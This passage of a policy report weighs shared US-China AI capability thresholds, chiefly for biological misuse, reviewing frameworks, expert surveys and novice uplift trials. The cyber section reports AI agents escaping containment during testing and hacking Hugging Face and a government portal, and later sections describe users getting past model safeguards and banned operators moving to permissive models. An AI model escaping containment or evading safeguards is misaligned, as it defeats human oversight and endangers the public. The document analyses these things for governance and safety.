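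Leading Chinese developers often release open-weight models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models closed. As a result, the same threshold can mean different things in the two countries even when the wording matches. A company that keeps control of its model can assess it with the safeguards switched on. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so an open-weight model has to be assessed on what it can do without them.

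*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adopts the existing red and yellow lines. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that an open model should count as having crossed them at a lower level of capability. They recommend that developers fine-tune the model for harmful purposes before release, to find out what an attacker could get from it. Developers should then release a model in the yellow zone in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of one in the red zone.

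Z.AI has already followed a similar procedure with its GLM-5.3 model. It let vetted security partners examine the model first, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that the procedure is practical, though one staged release by a company that helped write the rules is weak evidence about other developers.

On paper, this Chinese framework is stricter about a given capability in an open model than American frameworks are about the same capability in a closed one. But it could become less strict, because Tse and colleagues compare each model with what is already available and recommend only light measures for open models far less capable than the best closed ones. As American companies release more capable closed models, a Chinese developer could therefore justify releasing more capable open models.

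They also make the threshold depend on how well a society can withstand harm. A country that checks every order for synthetic DNA can tolerate a more capable model than a country that does not. This is sensible for one country, but an open-weight model is available everywhere on the day of its release. A Chinese developer could reasonably judge a model safe for China and still endanger a country with much weaker defences. A joint threshold would have to specify whose defences count. The most cautious choice would be the least prepared country's, which neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to welcome.

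The 2025 version of TC260's framework instead graded risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 has five grades, with detailed rules to follow for each industry. Under this method, the same model could be low-risk in a translation app and high-risk in a power station. That works well for regulating products but badly for pathogens, where a single user with a laptop may be enough to cause serious harm.

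### Who decides, and who has to obey

AI companies have tried before to set common rules across borders. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories, and the Chinese government did not sign the accompanying government statement.

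None of the twelve developers on METR's list is Chinese. Chinese companies mostly signed domestic commitments instead. The newer version of those commitments calls for companies to examine more thoroughly how people might misuse advanced AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, but this request includes no threshold and no promise to stop. Z.AI's work on the open-weight framework comes much closer to what the companies promised in Seoul two and a half years earlier.

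On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with Trump, agreeing to monitor their models' capabilities in "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Each company should also have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee to check that its controls work. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and it sets no capability level at which a company must act.

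The documents give the following answers on who judges a model and what happens next.

| Document | Who judges | What follows | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company frameworks | The developer | More safeguards or a pause; in some cases deletion of the model's weights | Mostly voluntary |
| June 2026 executive order | Security agencies with CAISI | A request for up to 30 days of access before release | Voluntary |
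| September 2026 accord | The company, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company fixes any problems found | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | The company, then third parties and regulators | Measures matched to the grade of risk | Not mandatory |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | The developer | Extra safeguards at yellow; limits on development or release at red | Voluntary |

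The last column makes the two systems look more alike than they are. Trump called the American accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), but a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no fine. A Chinese company would be unwise to treat version 3.0 of China's framework as optional. Regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise products, a law professor explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators carry out reviews and spot checks.

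Both the United States and China have binding rules on AI, but these mostly cover matters other than capability thresholds. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets them choose their own thresholds. China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which The Standard reports would be the first in the world. The Commerce Department's restriction on Fable 5 was binding, but it was based on export-control law and on who might use the model, not on a published capability threshold.

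The accord could soon bring the American companies closer to a common standard. At a meeting with the White House on 3 December 2026, they agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December, according to CNA. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor who has to judge whether a company's biosecurity monitoring is adequate will need some idea of what counts as a dangerous result. The accord does not require the six companies to agree on one definition or to publish it, but if they did both, Chinese evaluators could compare that definition with their own red and yellow lines.

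## Which danger is the best candidate for a first shared limit?

Experts in the two countries list much the same dangers. The main candidates for a first limit are biological and other CBRN misuse, cyberattack, loss of control, nuclear command, and military autonomy, meaning weapons and planning systems that act without waiting for a person. Ideally, the first limit would address a danger where both governments want the same outcome, officials can talk without giving away secrets, and the line is clear enough that both sides would know if someone crossed it.

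Nuclear command is the closest to a shared limit, and the US and Chinese leaders already discussed it in Lima in 2024, but a limit there would not cover the models that companies release. Biological misuse looks like the best place to start limiting those models, though the case for it is weaker than its supporters tend to suggest.

| Candidate | Do interests align? | Can officials discuss it safely? | Can they state a line? |
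|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and other CBRN misuse | Yes on the harm, less on who bears the cost | Thresholds yes, test details no | Yes, as a test of help to novices |
| Cyberattack | Against criminals, but not on state operations | Barely | For targets, perhaps; for capabilities, unlikely |
| Loss of control | On the outcome, but not on slowing down | Mostly | Not until they agree on a definition |
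| Nuclear command | Yes | Only in general terms | Yes, and they have one |
| Military autonomy | Weakly, since both want speed | Barely | Not yet |

### Thirteen experts and twelve topics

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for a government dialogue and published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. Seven of the 13 were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six work on AI safety or in Track 2 talks. All 13 scored each topic from 1 to 5, once for feasibility and once for value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, given how often such talks have failed. Value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

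The former officials and the Track 2 group broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from current or near-future models, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and renewed talks on nuclear risk.

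Thirteen people drawn from the author's own contacts can't represent either profession or either government. In a group of seven, one person changing a score from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 points, so the order of closely ranked topics means little. The officials were all American, so the poll is a poor guide to what the Chinese government would accept. Three of the four leading topics also overlap. A terrorist using a model to make a pathogen falls under CBRN threats, biosecurity controls and non-state actors, so anyone worried about that scenario would probably have given all three higher scores.

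The gap between the groups is more informative, because it appeared on nearly every topic. Former officials who had negotiated with China expected less from talks than people who work on AI risk did. This is a reason to be cautious about biology, which led the combined ranking even though the former officials gave it no better than even odds.

A bigger survey that included Chinese experts would help, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes one of AI experts in the United States and China. It predicts contradictory answers with no clear majority, but says the survey might reveal some unexpected agreement.

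### What 44 documents have in common

For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards and company reports. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read these line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled their differences by discussion.

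| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; poor interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; external audits; licensing; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; input controls; liability; pilot schemes |

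Agreement was strongest on ordinary product safety, where a shared limit would do least to prevent a catastrophe. Within the "dangerous capabilities" category, Siddiqui and colleagues called the overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks "quite strong". They found some common ground on cyber risks and less on loss of control, such as models that copy themselves or evade oversight, which American documents discussed far more than Chinese ones.

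Even on CBRN, the two countries were asking different questions. President Biden's executive order focused on how much AI adds to what a would-be attacker could already do with the internet. A Chinese state-linked think tank instead tested models for content about hazardous chemicals, which it treated as illegal content in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss certain substances and still give an attacker useful help in other ways.

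The study is also dated. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and Trump has since revoked the most important of those documents. The Chinese collection predates TC260's safety framework. The ranking also omits nuclear command and military autonomy. An earlier version, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, excluded topics that would be too sensitive. So the study gives some support to starting with biology, but we can't use it to judge whether biology is a better choice than the military subjects.

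### Biology and who pays for the limit

The best argument for biology is that both governments fear the same people. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that once belonged only to advanced state laboratories, and neither government benefits from that. A biological limit is also fairly easy to write down because developers already define one by how much a model helps a novice, although that help is hard to measure.

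The United States and China could agree on a biological threshold more safely than they could test for it side by side, because CBRN evaluations can expose national security information. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judge that rivals can write shared protocols with less risk than they can evaluate models together. Talks still carry some risk. Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Topics for track IIs* that even stressing AI-designed bioweapons as a priority can lead the other side to conclude, rightly or wrongly, that capabilities have increased. They nonetheless consider red lines a fairly safe subject, provided nobody brings unpublished results into the discussion.

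The two countries may disagree more about how a biological limit would affect their AI developers. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Chinese developers also release most of their models openly, so a strict limit would probably disrupt their business more. In their later article, MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure over open models as a backdoor way to restrain its competitiveness. A biological limit will be harder to agree on once the two governments discuss which models it would keep off the market.

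### Cyber is urgent, and both states want the tools

The case for starting with cyber is that the harm has already begun. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that in summer 2026 four American developers each disclosed that their AI agents had escaped containment while being tested on cybersecurity tasks. One OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xiao notes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI helped to contain it. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's agents also hacked into an Australian government data portal. If a similar accident hit a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might have little time to work out whether Washington had ordered it.

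Cyber is also the hardest subject to discuss, because each state uses the capability it would be trying to limit. A model that finds a flaw in a power grid's software can help the owner repair it, a criminal exploit it or an intelligence agency keep it for later. Both governments would like to stop the criminal without restricting their own agencies. Biology is different because both have formally renounced biological weapons.

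Bucknall and colleagues explain that even a technical discussion could help an attacker, because experts may need detailed knowledge of a country's infrastructure to estimate what AI could do to it. Sharing defensive tools is awkward for the same reason. Anthropic gave organisations in 15 countries access to its Mythos model so that they could strengthen their systems, but it included no Chinese institution and refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Paul Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, calls Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" in the United States.

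The two countries have tried a cyber limit before. During Xi's state visit in 2015, they agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to give their companies an advantage. Kimmel describes the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". Accusations have continued, and Jiang (2026), a paper by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, cites a Chinese complaint from October 2025 about American cyber breaches at China's national time centre.

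A limit on targets looks more promising than a limit on capabilities, because both states could keep their tools. Xiao suggests that the governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Before the September talks, the United States floated a narrower proposal, under which AI companies in both countries would "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked attacks. This would not restrict hacking by states, so the two governments could avoid the dispute over it.

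### The case for starting with loss of control

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued that the September dialogue should focus on loss of control. On this view, the two governments can cooperate out of self-interest, without trusting each other. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The party probably worries less about Chinese companies than about an American company rushing out a model under commercial pressure, so it should want to know how Washington plans to prevent that. This account of Beijing's thinking is plausible, but it is a guess.

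The think tank wanted American officials to open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and take questions from the Chinese side. It then proposed five results:

1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. A narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing the development of frontier models.
3. A working group, with a date for its next meeting, to compare how each country uses tests and restrictions to control the pace.
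4. A joint declaration that researchers should publish their latest work on aligning and controlling AI.
5. A joint statement by Trump and Xi on the risk of losing control.

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted the talks to separate such threats from mere technological competition. The post also demanded that the United States first prove that its rules bind its own companies, including through third-party audits. The Center for American Progress considers this condition mostly met, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from January 2028. This assessment seems generous because the federal framework for vetting models is still secret.

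The commitments the two governments made later that month roughly cover the first proposal and part of the third. They have not published a definition of a genuine threat. Slowing development is a much harder request, because it would restrain each country's own best laboratories, whereas a biological limit is aimed mainly at terrorists. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has pointed out that Chinese experts use "loss of control" in many senses.

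The research-sharing proposal has a problem too. The Center for American Progress argues that better alignment and control techniques give no lasting competitive advantage, but Guest and Williams note that some techniques for steering a model also make it more useful, so sharing them could strengthen a rival. They suggest sharing research on narrower subjects, such as detecting when a system is behaving abnormally.

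### Nuclear command and military autonomy

Neither government wants a malfunction to start a nuclear war, so their interests align better on this danger than on any other. Going beyond the Lima principle is difficult. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) proposes breaking nuclear systems down into deployment and decision steps, then identifying the risks at each step. It also proposes extending human control to other strategic weapons, starting with Track 2 talks because the definition of those weapons is unsettled.

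Other proposals come from a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua, described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would allow only humans to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. These rules are clear, but each government would largely have to trust the other to follow them. Sheena Greitens, in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, notes that any use of AI in nuclear command and control is hard to verify.

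Military autonomy in general is a worse place to start. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its adversaries. An American commander could hardly ignore that. Jiang wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together so that they don't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy, which is already a problem with the Shenzhen understanding. Sun advises against rushing into substantive military talks and sees more room for cooperation on civilian AI.

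### What Chinese experts would put on the agenda

As of early September, Beijing had not set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, and Xiao says this let the United States shape much of it. Of her three categories of risk, she would start with misuse by non-state actors, particularly cyber and biological misuse. For malfunctions, she wants a joint technical working group on testing, incident reporting and responsible release. She thinks child protection and employment may be the easiest subjects for showing goodwill, although they would not produce the kind of threshold discussed here.

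Sun's civilian list includes loss of control, biosecurity and terrorist use of AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, in *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), lists cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control, critical infrastructure and red lines in nuclear command, but not biology. Chinese support for a biological limit is therefore real but uneven, and American negotiators shouldn't assume that Beijing sees it as the obvious first step.

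Cai's main condition is reciprocity. She would accept shared terminology, exchanges on testing methods and compatible evaluation formats. She rejects any arrangement in which one country writes the standards and inspects the other, or in which one country's test results count as an international standard. She also rules out intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering details, and opposes using safety as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange.

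For a biological limit, this means the two countries would have to write the test together. Washington could not run an American test on Chinese models and then cite the results as proof of danger. Each country would probably test its own models, which would also help protect secrets, since evaluators could share a protocol without showing each other everything they found. But each government would then have to rely on results reported by the other's evaluators.

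## Can anyone measure when AI makes a biological attack easier?

The United States and China would have to agree on what a biological test should measure before they could write one together. Most proposals focus on uplift, which is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of success compared with other tools. Nobody can measure this directly for a real attack, because that would mean letting people attempt one. Researchers instead use substitutes such as exam questions, written plans and safer laboratory work, and these have given conflicting results.

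### Help for whom, with what, compared with what

A model might help an amateur do passable technical work and still be useless to a professional. Anthropic therefore has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with an undergraduate-level science background, according to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the very rare expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need for a novel weapon.

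An attack also has several stages, including planning, getting materials, making the agent and releasing it. Suppose an amateur has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of four stages, or one in 10,000 overall. A model that guaranteed success at the planning stage would raise the overall chance tenfold, to one in 1,000, but the amateur would still fail 99.9% of the time. The model would seem very dangerous under a threshold based on the ratio, but hardly dangerous under one based on the added chance of success.

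The result of an uplift study also depends on its baseline. Most studies compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. That was a natural comparison in 2023, but search engines now show AI answers by default, and anyone can download an open-weight model.

Governments would also have to say which kind of AI they mean. "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing," the researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* General chatbots can explain, plan and troubleshoot. Models trained on genetic data can propose new sequences, which mostly helps people who already know how to use them. Nearly all the evidence on uplift concerns chatbots.

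### Tests on a screen

The best-known knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the test in 2025, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

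Zhang and colleagues tested whether people using the model would gain that ability. They gave novices biology problems from eight sets of tasks, all done on a computer. Ten participants without a science background worked through many questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with AI or with only the internet.

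Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They outscored experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. This may overstate their performance relative to experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

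The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were probably making some answers worse. More generally, test scores measure what a model can do when an evaluator asks it a well-formed question, but an amateur attacker may not know which question to ask.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance with hands-on laboratory work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. The researchers blocked AI for the other group, including the AI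 summaries in search results.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks modelled on producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant finished all three core tasks.

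| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the core tasks: planners' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Finished the core tasks: experts' and superforecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Finished the core tasks: result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Finished the cell-culture task: result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The planners' assumption and the survey's overall forecast both implied that AI would more than double the success rate. But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance, on the same assumptions.

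The researchers also found signs that AI helped. For each of 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more of the AI group than of the other group reached the step, and the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely reading is a modest benefit, though the range includes no benefit.

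Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had proposed a threshold of an additional 10% of science graduates succeeding at a similar piece of work. For the core tasks in this trial, a standard 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher. The models of mid-2025 were therefore probably below a threshold of that kind, at least for these people over eight weeks. But the same data could not have shown whether the models had reached a threshold defined as a doubling of the success rate. If two governments agreed to run a trial without choosing between these measures, each could claim that the result supported its position.

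### Why the model passes and the novice fails

The two studies tested similar models with similar participants, but one found a fourfold improvement and the other found almost none. Both results could be right. Experts write the questions in most biology tests and use terms a beginner wouldn't know. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also fail to recognise a wrong answer or to think of the right follow-up. In their trial, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials for one of the tasks. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

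Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture to it. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became somewhat less confident in the models, while the people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them.

These obstacles may not last. The trial is more than a year old, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. Hands-on skill may also come to matter less. OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a target protein by 40%, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments on DNA. Turner (2026),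 in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built, stocked and repaired the laboratory, and that its makers did not test whether novices could use it for anything dangerous. Even so, a threshold based on what amateurs can do by hand could become outdated fairly quickly.

### How "cannot rule out" became the trigger

Developers have to decide on safeguards before releasing a model, and few would wait for an eight-week trial. Knowledge tests are quick, and they are good at identifying models too weak to be dangerous. A model that can't answer questions a competent student could is unlikely to guide anyone through the harder work. A high score proves much less, so when models began to pass the tests, developers could no longer use the results as evidence of safety, but they didn't have proof of danger either.

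Anthropic and OpenAI followed this pattern when they took precautions in mid-2025. Anthropic cited rising scores as the reason for its stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI said that it lacked "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI has since used the "cannot rule out" wording for critical cyber capabilities too. The novices in Hong's study used Opus 4 among other models in summer 2025, and access to AI did not make them noticeably more likely to finish, so the precaution was probably early. This is a weak objection to it, because inconveniencing scientists with a false alarm is much less harmful than missing a danger that could kill a great many people.

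The inconvenience to biologists can be large, though. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August revision that cut these diversions by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

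Anthropic's judgements have become less certain as its models have improved. In the system card for Mythos 5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The CB-1 finding was also partly a precaution. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model for such weapons.

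For trained biologists, the main evidence comes from planning exercises. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which participants who used that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used an older one. That is a real improvement, but if any one of these failures would be enough to make a plan fail, the better group was still some way from a workable plan. MCNAIR, in an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, noted how far the company's judgement on CB-2 depends on tests like this, which take a lot of expert time.

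"Cannot rule out" would be an awkward standard to put in an agreement. Whether a model meets it depends on the evaluator's knowledge as well as the model, so a laboratory with harder tests could clear a model that a laboratory with easier tests could not. The standard also stops distinguishing between models once most of them meet it. Anthropic treats several of its models as having reached CB-1, and Shanghai AI Laboratory could not clear most of the 18 models it examined in 2025. A shared threshold at this level could still determine which models need safeguards, but it would do little to show which of them is more dangerous.

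### Models trained on genomes

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have had a fairly limited net effect on biosecurity so far, according to Enikos's *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of a New York Times analysis. He thinks AI's effect could grow as models designed for biological research improve.

Scientists have already used an AI model to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and published the result in *Science* in 2026. Wain-Hobson reports in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm* that the model was trained on 14,266 genomes of one group of bacterial viruses. The scientists built 285 of its designs, and 16 (5.6%) worked. Wain-Hobson wonders whether to call this a success or a failure. For judging danger, the 16 that worked matter more than the 269 that didn't, since a laboratory that can build hundreds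 of candidates doesn't need most of them to work. But Wain-Hobson argues that far less data exists on the traits that would let an animal virus spread between people, so the method may not work for those viruses.

A researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering takes a middle position in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He thinks AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks and let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but can't invent a virus from nothing. He also thinks an attacker would still need supplies that others control. He criticises more dismissive colleagues, including Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, but grants that they know both AI and virus design, so the disagreement is partly among people who understand the tools.

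A threshold for these models would need a different measure from one for chatbots. The natural choice is the share of a model's designs that work, compared with the share that human experts achieve. Evaluators can measure this on viruses that infect only bacteria, but measuring it on dangerous human viruses would mean making them. Any joint test would therefore have to assume that success with the harmless viruses predicts success with the dangerous ones, which nobody has shown.

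The two kinds of AI are also becoming harder to tell apart. *Section 2* reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview, a general model, beat the 75th percentile of leading American specialists at using machine learning to relate genetic sequences to their function, but did not consistently match the 90th.

### Working scientists with hidden addresses

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes five cases in which people in countries Anthropic does not serve used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. This was the first such evidence from a company's own platform. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and did not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

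Anthropic's filters stopped only some of these attempts, though press accounts described them as blocked. In one case, a filter stopped a request for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The request came through a reseller's platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later sent the refused questions to other companies' more permissive models. In another case, the filters kept a bird-flu researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. A third user had the much stronger Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour, and no filter stopped it. The filters did little to stop two researchers working on toxins, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

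All five cases involved people with scientific training, and in several the work had links to a state institution or programme. A threshold for novices would miss all five, while one for experts would have to deal with research that looks the same whether its purpose is a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that filters alone can't separate civilian research from weapons work, and that companies should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

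Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who saw the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using American models. But Jacob Klein, who leads the Anthropic team that found the cases, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

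### Triggers before a crisis

Raj Panjabi, the White House's top biosecurity official under President Biden, thinks governments should set their triggers in advance. In 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi said to wait, because his team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and data from nearby hospitals showed no unusual rise in cases. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that this rule kept officials from ignoring a real emergency or inventing one.

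He proposes three triggers for AI. The first is evidence that someone without advanced training used AI to solve laboratory problems that previously required an expert. The second is that someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a company that makes DNA, or that such a sequence appears in an automated laboratory. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. A chatbot answering a dangerous question would not count, because a person who has the answer may still be unable to carry out the work.

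Setting triggers early seems right, especially for two governments that would otherwise argue about each alarm during a crisis. But his bird-flu trigger worked because officials had several years of hospital records for comparison. No such records exist for AI uplift, and "substantially" doesn't specify a numerical threshold. Governments would also need most of the actions he attaches to the triggers, such as independent testing before release and tools for tracing AI-designed sequences, already in place to detect that a trigger had been met.

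### What each state thinks the other can do

Nathan Paxton doubts that measured capability would drive states' behaviour. His paper *Trump-Xi Summit*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, published during Xi's visit in September 2026, draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis argued that leaders act more on their reading of ambiguous signals than on facts, that they tend to assume the worst of a rival, and that suspicion in one area spreads to others.

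American politicians and AI executives say that AI may become immensely powerful and that China should not share in the gains. Paxton thinks Chinese leaders could take this as a threat despite any reassurances from Washington, and might then reconsider whether the United States would seek a biological weapon. Each country would see the other's precautions as preparations for biological warfare. An arms race could begin even if AI had not changed what either country could build.

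Paxton gives no evidence that Chinese leaders have reasoned this way, and he concedes that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, which gives states a reason not to want them. But the reaction to Anthropic's cases shows how the process might start. The company said it couldn't determine intent, but a former senior official immediately took the cases as signs of weapons programmes. If Paxton is right, an accurate test that one side ran in secret would do little to calm the other. Joint testing might do more if both governments believed the results.

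### How exact a shared line could be

The two governments could already define a fairly precise test for novices by specifying the participants (science graduates with no laboratory experience), the tasks, the time allowed, the baseline and the models it includes, and whether to measure improvement in percentage points or as a ratio. But they could not work out precisely what the result means for the chance of an attack, because nobody knows how success at safe tasks translates into success at dangerous ones.

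Trials are also too slow to judge every model. Hong's team finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February, by which time developers had moved on to newer models. It would be more workable to give each model a quick knowledge test and occasionally run a large trial to check whether the test's threshold is set at the right level. A model that matched experts on the agreed questions would need safeguards unless its developer could show that novices gained little from it. This rule would give a yes-or-no answer, but with many false alarms.

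The threshold would be much vaguer for trained biologists, because the evidence on them is mostly about written plans. It would also be much vaguer for models trained on genomes, whose risks have to be inferred from a few results with harmless viruses. No public trial has covered state programmes, and neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to volunteer its defence scientists for one.

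## What biological limits could both countries adopt?

Some biological limits don't require measuring uplift, which is hard to do. The main proposals are to screen orders for synthetic DNA, require safeguards on AI models, and ban the use of AI for biological weapons outright. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs both physical material and advice. Screening would control access to the material, and safeguards would limit the advice a model gives.

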